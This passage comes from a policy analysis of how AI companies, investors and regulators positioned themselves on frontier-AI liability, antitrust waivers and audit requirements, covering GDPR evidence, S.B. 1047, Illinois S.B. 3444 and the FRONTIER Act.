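The closest real test is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Most of its duties apply to companies of every size, so it gives some idea of what can happen when rules have no revenue threshold.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15%. Concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%, as Google and Facebook gained a larger share of the remaining business. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

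Small firms also seem to have lost more profit. Frey and Presidente's 2022 working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* estimated that the law cut the profits of exposed companies by 8% on average. The loss was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest lost little or nothing. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave and roughly halved the arrival of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have misused personal data, in which case their loss was partly the purpose of the law.

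These studies suggest that uniform duties hurt small firms more, but they do not show that large firms want them. American technology companies lobbied hard to soften the data law while it was in draft. Google could gain a larger share of a shrinking market and still prefer that the law had never passed. The comparison with frontier AI is also loose, because the data law applied to a vast number of ordinary businesses, whereas training costs already keep most firms out of frontier development.

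### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. The accusation of self-interest became a public dispute in September 2026, when an AI company asked for an exception to these restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and did not think officials had to take part in them (quoted request in Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*).

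Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, objected three days later. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was worried that companies were asking for regulations that would keep out newcomers while also asking for permission to work together. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, said the companies seemed to want a cartel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also warned against special treatment, though his concern was liability.

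Suppose three leading developers each spend $3 billion a year on faster training, mainly to avoid falling behind one another. If all three agree to stop, each saves that money and loses no customers to the other two. A fourth developer outside the agreement could then overtake them, unless it was too far behind or regulation slowed it down as well. Regulation that binds outsiders would protect the savings and also make the slowdown safer, since an agreement that one developer can ignore doesn't control the risk.

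OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that they did not need a waiver. Several antitrust experts agreed, citing an official statement that allows companies to share information about cyberattacks. In 2025, Ball had suggested an alternative: a neutral intermediary could pass safety information between developers. He noted that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was already doing this. The Mercatus Center had asked the authorities to treat genuine joint research ventures as good for competition when they are limited to work such as research, testing and validation.

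But the two sides were partly talking about different things. The official statement dates from 2014 and covers technical information such as the signs of an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on development pace, model capabilities or release timing. Lehane could be right about ordinary safety talks while Amodei was right that agreeing on a slowdown carried legal risk. Within days, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. The complaint relied on the companies' public statements.

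By October the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson repeated his objection, and two former antitrust officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also argued existing law was adequate. The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

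Gomez's objection needs the same scrutiny as Amodei's request. Cohere competes with the companies that would have received the waiver, so it had a commercial reason to oppose it. Gomez may still be right, since smaller competitors are often the first to notice that a rule will exclude them.

Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain as an attempt to form a cartel. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it postponed the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January without any agreement that competitors would do the same. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for legislation to set industry-wide speed limits. InfoCom reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try only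 14 days on its own. A company that fears losing ground would behave this way, but so would one that wants the law to preserve its lead, because a waiting period slows followers as well as leaders.

### How often technology companies ask for barriers

Ball doubts that technology companies behave as Stigler predicted. He wrote that the industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". He argued that large companies had more often found ways to profit from existing rules, and gave Amazon's growth under American antitrust law as his example.

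He supported this claim with a single article about one company, so it is more useful as a warning against assuming the worst than as a finding about the industry. Technology companies also had fewer chances to ask for such barriers when legislators proposed few rules with large fixed costs. Ball too has a position to defend, because he favours a system in which developers that volunteer for private oversight receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

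He expects more pressure from other industries. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could lobby for rules that make AI products less useful, and he cites a Nevada bill requiring licensed professionals to review AI's work. These professions would be raising rivals' costs, with AI developers as the rivals. When a profession asks for strict AI rules, an adviser should therefore check who would be paid for the extra work.

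A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators in October 2026 also counts against the idea that leading developers simply want the strictest rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A weak bill can still burden small competitors if its paperwork is expensive, but a company that mainly wanted to exclude them would have had little reason to propose weaker rules than those in the bill already before Congress.

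### Predictions to compare with the record

The table combines the gains from weak rules with the gains from burdening competitors. It assumes that each actor cares only about profit, which makes the predictions easy to test but probably too cynical in some cases. Google belongs in several rows, and its stake in Anthropic gives it mixed interests even within a row. A single speech is weak evidence against a prediction, but repeated lobbying for an amendment is much stronger evidence because it costs money and can change the law.

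| Actor | Audits | Liability | Enforcement | Reason | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies with an AI laboratory (Google, Meta) | Accept auditors they hire; oppose government-assigned auditors and long delays | Want a broad shield | Prefer small fixed fines to a share of turnover | They can easily afford fixed costs but have the most to lose in court | Sustained support for strict liability or turnover-based fines |
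| Leading developers that mainly sell models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Support audits close to their current practice that also bind competitors | Want a safe harbour for firms that pass an audit | Want checks on competitors but modest penalties | The audit adds little to their costs and could limit lawsuits | Support for government-assigned auditors with no safe harbour in return |
| Developers just above a revenue threshold | Oppose them, or ask for a higher threshold | Want a shield, but will spend less to get one | Want few inspections and time to correct faults | Fixed costs take a large share of their revenue | A request for a lower threshold or a more expensive audit |
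| Small developers below the threshold | Support audits that bind only larger firms | Have little interest in a shield | Favour strict enforcement against larger firms | The costs fall on competitors, and they have little to lose in court | A campaign against rules that they never expect to face |
| Open-weight developers | Accept tests before release; oppose duties to monitor later use | Want a shield for harm from altered copies | Oppose penalties for failing to recall a model | They cannot control copies after release | Acceptance of liability for altered copies |
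| Cloud companies | Mind audits of developers less than duties to check customers | Want developers, not hosts, to pay for harm | Oppose orders to cut off customers | They earn money from almost every developer's computing | Support for compulsory customer checks |
| Chipmakers | Oppose audits that slow training | Care mainly if damages shrink customers' budgets | Oppose tracking of chips after sale | Their sales depend on how much customers build | Support for limits on training |
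| Venture investors | Oppose audits that reach their start-ups | Want shields for the companies they own | Favour light enforcement | Rules can lower share prices, while investors rarely pay for harm | Support for expensive audits with no exemption for small firms |
| Businesses that build on others' models | Support audits of developers | Want developers to pay for faults in the model | Favour strict enforcement against developers | They get safer products partly at the developer's expense | Opposition to audits that bind only developers |

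## Checking the record on liability

If companies cared only about profit, Google and Meta would want a broad liability shield, while OpenAI and Anthropic would want a safe harbour for developers that pass an audit. We can check this against the companies' positions on two state bills. California's S.B. 1047 would have made developers liable for more harm, and Illinois's S.B. 3444 would have protected them from lawsuits over the worst disasters. Supporting the Illinois bill is a clearer sign that a company wants a shield than opposing the California one, because a company can oppose new liability without wanting to take away victims' existing right to sue.

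### What S.B. 1047 would have made developers answer for

S.B. 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. Critical harms included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with mass casualties. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

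The words "materially enabling" made developers responsible for some crimes by other people. Suppose a hacker used a model to shut down a hospital chain and caused $3 billion in damage. The developer could have been liable if it had failed to take reasonable care and the model had either carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it. The developer would not have been liable if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere.

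Reasonable care is a negligence standard, so a careful developer would have owed nothing. The attorney general would have enforced the law, holding developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Victims would have kept their right to sue for negligence.

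An earlier version of the bill set penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained about this in a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million. Both are much larger than the $1 million cap in California's current law, but still small compared with the $300 million safety measure in the earlier example. To a rich developer, the prospect of paying damages would have mattered more than the penalties.

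### What companies and investors said about it

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks concern national security and differing state laws would slow the industry down. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI did object to making state agencies responsible for safety protocols. But OpenAI did not mention liability, so readers cannot tell from the letter what it wanted the law on damages to be.

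Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (Local News Matters, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024). Meta argued that developers would stop publishing their models if they feared being responsible for everything other people did with them. Meta executive Rob Sherman objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Meta was then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, so its objection was in line with its business interests.

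Google and Meta also belonged to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that kept opposing the bill after legislators softened it in August. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) objected to liability for "failing to guarantee against harmful uses of their models by third parties". By then the bill required reasonable care, a much weaker standard than a guarantee. The letter is still useful evidence that liability for other people's misuse remained one of the industry's complaints.

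Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made the fullest legal argument. Wiener had said that developers were liable under existing law. The firm replied that most people use software under a contract, and that courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses in such cases. This is a fair point about a customer who loses money because a chatbot gave bad advice, but a weak one about the disasters the bill covers, whose victims would mostly be injured or killed and might never have dealt with the developer.

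The firm also complained that the $100 million threshold would not spare start-ups for long, because many were already raising more than that to train models. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) warned of "severe unintended consequences". More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the investor Y Combinator that claimed developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this. At the time, the bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, but an honest failure to foresee a crime would not have been perjury.

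Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, thought liability was the companies' real worry, because technology firms were not used to it. The letters from Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and CCIA fit his explanation. OpenAI's letter neither supports nor contradicts it.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training its own frontier models, supported the bill. His support is weaker evidence of xAI's commercial interests than a proposed amendment would have been, because a public endorsement takes little effort and he had warned about the dangers of AI for years. If xAI's profits were his motive, he must have expected the bill to burden competitors more than xAI.

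### Anthropic's request for liability after the harm

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it could not support the bill as written but would if legislators adopted all its detailed amendments. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

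Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before a disaster, the state could act only if the developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a disaster, the developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed materially to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

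This differs from the safe harbour that Anthropic was predicted to favour if it cared only about profit. The company volunteered for liability for its customers' crimes, and only a good protocol would protect it in court. A purely commercial developer in its position would be expected to resist both.

The proposal also had commercial advantages for Anthropic. In 2024 the company was far smaller than when it later listed at $1.5 trillion. A large enough disaster would have cost more than it could pay, so removing most of the earlier checks would have left part of the risk with the public. Anthropic was also one of the few companies that already had a detailed protocol, which gave it a head start under a standard based on best practice.

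Other requests would have reduced Anthropic's exposure more directly. The company wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, narrower protection for employees who report problems, and no new state agency for frontier models. It also asked legislators to drop a requirement that cloud companies check their customers, arguing that federal rules already required this. Each request has a plausible public justification, but each would also have made things easier for Anthropic or its suppliers.

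### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account. A summary by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, gives the changes item by item:

- Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Legislators removed the perjury clause and the explicit power to order a model's shutdown or deletion.
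- They also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency.
- "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe became "reasonable care", and the quality of a developer's protocol would count in judging whether it had taken such care.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model would have no duties as a developer.

According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments also added requirements that developers publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, and that the state issue binding rules for auditors.

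The limit on penalties went further than Anthropic had asked in one respect. Anthropic had been willing to let the state punish a developer that published no protocol or lied about one. After the amendment, a developer that did either without causing harm or an imminent threat would have faced a court order but no civil penalty. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* also concluded that the amendments had shifted liability to after the event.

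On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It continued to accept liability, listing shared responsibility for foreseeable misuse among the main benefits. Its remaining objections were to supervision, specifically the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm.

Both houses passed the amended bill by wide margins at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. That argument supports widening the bill at least as much as rejecting it, and it is almost the opposite of the start-ups' complaint that the bill covered too many companies. The timing of the veto makes industry influence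 possible, but we can't tell from the message alone whether Newsom vetoed the bill because of lobbying or his own judgement.

### Europe's abandoned rules on evidence

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who had trouble proving their case. It would have let a court order the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about the system. If the claimant proved that the provider was at fault, and it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced what the system did, the court could have presumed that it had, though the provider could have tried to disprove this.

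The directive would have raised victims' chance of winning against careless companies, much as the audit report did in the earlier example, without making careful companies pay. A company that relied on victims' lack of evidence had good reason to oppose the directive even if it accepted negligence liability in principle.

Technology trade associations argued that the directive would duplicate other European rules. In February 2025, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Member states and legislators also had doubts, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of any one developer's influence. A revised product-liability directive remains in place, and from December 2026 it makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, as noted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

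### OpenAI's support for a shield in Illinois

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (S.B. 3444) in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would be liable for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so carelessness alone would not make it liable.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The hospital attack would probably fall outside this definition because a human intruder directed it. The shield would also not have affected the dozen lawsuits Axios counts against OpenAI over alleged wrongful deaths and other harms from ChatGPT, if each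 concerned fewer than 100 victims. It covered only disasters, where damages would be largest and victims would most need a defendant able to pay.

To qualify for the liability shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report summarising its test results. It could redact both to protect trade secrets. The protocol had to state whether and how outsiders would assess the model, but the bill did not require an outside assessment. The developer had to follow its protocol before releasing the model. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would monitor a model it ran itself, but the text did not make the shield depend on following the protocol after release.

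A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had already signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and had testing agreements with the federal government, so they could probably have obtained the shield with little new work. The bill would therefore have rewarded these companies for what they already did, without giving them much reason to improve it.

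The Illinois bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or with computing that cost more than $100 million. S.B. 1047 had used nearly the same figures to spare smaller developers from new duties, but in Illinois the threshold would have denied them the shield. A start-up that spent $50 million on computing to train its model would have remained liable for carelessness, while a competitor that spent $500 million would not. The threshold would therefore have favoured the rich companies that gain most from a shield.

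Even a rich developer might have gained somewhat less from the Illinois bill than from the full shield in the earlier example, because a court could decide that a developer was reckless if it knew about the safety measure and skipped it.

OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described this as a change from mostly fighting restrictive bills to backing a permissive one. The bill's safe harbour required no audit, so the prediction about OpenAI was, if anything, too generous to the company.

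OpenAI could reasonably have valued other parts of the bill. It would have required any developer that wanted protection from liability to publish safety information, and it would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. But a legislature can require publication without offering that protection, as California did in S.B. 53. These features therefore don't explain why OpenAI would need to support the liability clause.

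Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would probably have qualified for the shield. Its opposition is better evidence against the profit-only prediction than its letters on S.B. 1047, because here it turned down a benefit. A commercial motive is still possible. If Anthropic intended to keep paying for precautions anyway, the shield would have saved it less than it saved a careless competitor. Opposing the bill also improved its reputation, and it risked little by doing so if it expected the bill to fail.

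The bill never came to a vote. The Senate returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois lawmakers instead passed S.B. 315, which requires outside audits and lets only the attorney general enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims cannot sue under that law, but that alone does not stop them from suing for ordinary negligence.

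### Bessent's claim that the labs wanted an exemption

On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He added that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they built. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he told CNBC six days later that the labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield".

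The public request that week came from Amodei, who asked for the antitrust waiver. It would limit one kind of liability, because customers could no longer sue the companies for agreeing to slow down. But a hospital or an injured person could still sue over harm done by a model. Bessent seems to have confused these two kinds of liability when he described the labs as offering to slow down in exchange for "a waiver on liability".

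Bessent's charge fits OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois bill much better. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* mentioned both that bill and Amodei's waiver, but did not identify any new request for protection from damages. Companies may have made one in private, but Bessent's testimony is weak evidence of that because he named no company or document. It should not count against Anthropic.

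Senator Cynthia Lummis did propose a federal liability shield, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products. Developers would have had to publish technical information about their models and would have remained liable for recklessness. The bill came more than a year before Amodei's essay and dealt with professional mistakes, so it cannot be the request Bessent meant when he spoke of a slowdown.

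An adviser who hears that "the labs" want an exemption should therefore ask which lab wants it, which claims it would block and where the request appears in writing. An adviser who asked this in September 2026 would have been able to distinguish OpenAI's record from Anthropic's, and an antitrust waiver from protection against victims' lawsuits.

### Good reasons to limit liability

Misuse by other people is a real difficulty for developers, because a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot check everyone's intentions, and criminals lie about theirs. If it had to pay for every crime in which its model played some part, it might withdraw a product that does far more good than harm. Anthropic answered this objection in its July letter. It argued that courts would not blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on its laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it, whereas a developer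 can train a model to refuse. This is a convincing reason to require reasonable care, but not to make a careful developer pay when a determined criminal gets past good safeguards.

Causation is often uncertain too. An attacker may combine several models with published research, and a developer could pay for harm that would have happened without its model. Courts can sometimes infer fault without understanding how a system works. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. Her example is less useful for a biological attack, where a model may have supplied only a small part of what the attacker knew. But if victims cannot prove that a model contributed, the developer should win without a liability shield, so a shield matters most when victims can prove it. A shield also spares developers the cost of weak lawsuits and the risk of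 a mistaken verdict, but legislators could reduce these with clearer rules of evidence.

The case for limiting liability is strongest for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. Developers that give models away also cannot charge more to cover future damages, so liability could stop them from releasing models that are valuable to everyone else. Mozilla (2024) argued, in a letter with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, that responsibility should depend on each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. By that standard, the developer should answer for its decision to publish and the tests it runs beforehand, since it controls both, and a company that later alters the model should answer for the alteration.

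S.B. 1047 partly made this division. Someone who spent more than $10 million adapting a covered model could become a developer with duties of their own. According to Calvin's summary, the original developer would be responsible for a dangerous altered copy only if its model had materially helped the attacker, and not if the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. Meta could still reasonably worry about cheap alterations that removed its safeguards, since a court might decide that Meta should have foreseen them.

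All three difficulties are mainly arguments against strict liability, which developers are unlikely to face under current American law. Ryan Calo, another law professor quoted by Axios, expects courts to require proof of negligence if they see AI as socially useful. S.B. 3444 would have blocked claims even when the model was closed, its contribution to the harm was clear and victims could prove negligence. The best arguments for limiting liability therefore do not support the shield OpenAI backed.

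### How the predictions compare with the record

| Company or investor | Bill | Position | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | S.B. 1047 | Opposed it and asked for federal rules, without mentioning liability | Unclear |
| OpenAI | S.B. 3444 | Supported it | Yes, though the shield required no audit |
| Anthropic | S.B. 1047, July 2024 | Asked for liability after harm to replace most earlier enforcement | Mostly no: it accepted liability for misuse, but on terms that suited it |
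| Anthropic | S.B. 1047, as amended | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | No |
| Anthropic | S.B. 3444 | Opposed it | No |
| Google | S.B. 1047 | Opposed it, and its trade group objected to liability for misuse | Partly: it resisted new liability but did not ask for a shield |
| Meta | S.B. 1047 | Objected to responsibility for other people's use of open models | Mostly yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | S.B. 1047 | Opposed new civil liability | Partly: it resisted new liability but did not ask for a shield |
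| xAI | S.B. 1047 | Musk supported it | No, but a personal endorsement is weak evidence |

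## Checking the record on audits

A developer that picks and pays its own auditor gives up little control. The earlier predictions were therefore that OpenAI and Anthropic would support such audits, Google and Meta would accept them, and all four would resist auditors assigned by a government. Since early 2025, legislators in California and New York have removed audit requirements from bills, Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, and members of Congress have proposed another. Comparing versions of these bills gives a better idea of what companies would accept than the companies' general statements about safety.

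### Audit duties that disappeared in 2025

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's S.B. 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier AI safety bill, S.B. 1047. The July 2025 version would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they were following their own published safety protocols. Legislators removed this requirement in early September, shortly before the final votes. The law Newsom signed later that month requires developers to publish a safety framework but does not require them to use outside assessors.

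California's amendment records show which words changed but not who requested the change. Technology companies are the most likely source, because they had fought earlier audit requirements as too burdensome. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency, which could have spared OpenAI a separate Californian audit.

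Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 on 8 September, days after the audits were removed from the bill. The timing would fit a private request to remove them, but Anthropic might equally have backed the bill with the audits included, since they were more than four years away and developers would have chosen the auditors. Its support for the bill without audits suggests that it wasn't counting on them to burden smaller competitors.

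New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The bill Assembly member Alex Bores introduced in March 2025 required yearly independent audits, but legislators dropped them before both houses passed it in June. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December is close to the Californian law. Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 72 hours according to CSIS, but they don't have to hire an auditor. CSIS also notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections found in most of the frameworks it compared. New York therefore can't rely on required audits or protected employees to reveal that a developer is ignoring its own framework.

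### Who signed Europe's code of practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version in July 2025. The third draft included a commitment to obtain an outside assessment before releasing a model that posed systemic risks, the Act's term for the most serious risks. The final code kept that commitment, with the exceptions described earlier. Since few organisations can do this work, the exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator could apply quite often.

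OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

The signatures mostly fit the predictions, because the code lets the developer choose the evaluator. Meta's refusal is harder to classify, because Meta objected to the whole code and not to outside evaluation in particular. Refusing also didn't exempt Meta from government checks, since the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, whether or not the developer has signed. All these companies were expected to dislike this kind of government-assigned audit, and signing the code was one way to make it less likely.

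### Illinois and California return to audits

In 2026, two Illinois bills, S.B. 3261 and S.B. 315, provided for yearly independent audits of developers with revenue above $500 million, starting in 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that legislators passed S.B. 315 shortly before a federal proposal appeared in June.

The Illinois law left large developers with less to gain from opposing audits elsewhere. Until then, a developer that defeated an audit bill avoided the cost of an audit. Now a large developer can expect to pay for one anyway, so a similar federal audit would add little to its costs and could even save it money by replacing several different state audits.

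OpenAI welcomed the law. On 15 July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California, New York and Illinois were helping the country move "toward a common baseline". He called the process "reverse federalism", meaning that states agree on similar rules first and the federal government then builds a national standard from them. His praise for Illinois is some evidence that OpenAI could accept compulsory audits, though he presented the state laws as steps towards a federal one.

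California also considered S.B. 813, which would create a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, and A.B. 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills. A framework or a set of standards does not by itself require developers to undergo audits, so backing these bills commits the companies to less than backing the Illinois duty would.

OpenAI's endorsement also came late. The legislature approved S.B. 813 on 31 August (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026). Nine days later, OpenAI announced its support for that bill and three others (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). The governor could still have vetoed S.B. 813, so the endorsement had some value, but it came too late to help the bill through the legislature.

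### What Congress proposed

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have ordered extra audits at any time.

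The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, two trade groups whose members include many large technology companies, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO among those who scrutinised the draft's preemption clause. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

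Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. It divides outside checks into a yearly compliance audit and a continuing assessment by an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The table compares both with the June draft, using the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

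| | June draft | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who does the work | A licensed auditor | Any competent outsider with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed verifier |
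| Who hires them | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What they check | Whether the developer follows its safety plan | Whether the developer follows its safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| How often | Every six months | Every year | At least every six months |

The change reduced the number of companies that need a licensed auditor but made the auditor's job harder. A compliance auditor can find that a developer fully followed a poor safety plan, but a verifier has to judge whether the plan itself is good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

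The spending test also brings in well-funded laboratories that sell very little. If the compliance audit costs $20 million a year, as in the earlier example, it would take 6% of the AI budget of a developer that spends $1 billion over three years and 0.6% for one that spends $10 billion, although the larger developer would also have to pay the verifier. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

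The developer may pay the compliance auditor, but the payment must not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, though it can require the auditor to read the records on its premises without taking notes. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The verifier works under stricter conditions. It sends each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to the final report before officials see it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to stop using the model.

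Without such an emergency, the verifier has less power. A developer must tell the verifier what it will do about each recommendation, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not list ignoring a recommendation as a punishable violation, although the Commerce Department could later write rules that require corrective action.

Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day counts as a new violation. A developer that broke the rules for a whole year could owe up to $365 million. In the earlier example, skipping a set of tests saved a developer $50 million. If the bill required those tests, the maximum penalty for skipping them for a year would deter the developer once the chance of being caught reached about 14%. A developer that refused to hire an auditor would be much more likely to be punished, because anyone could see that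 it had published no audit report.

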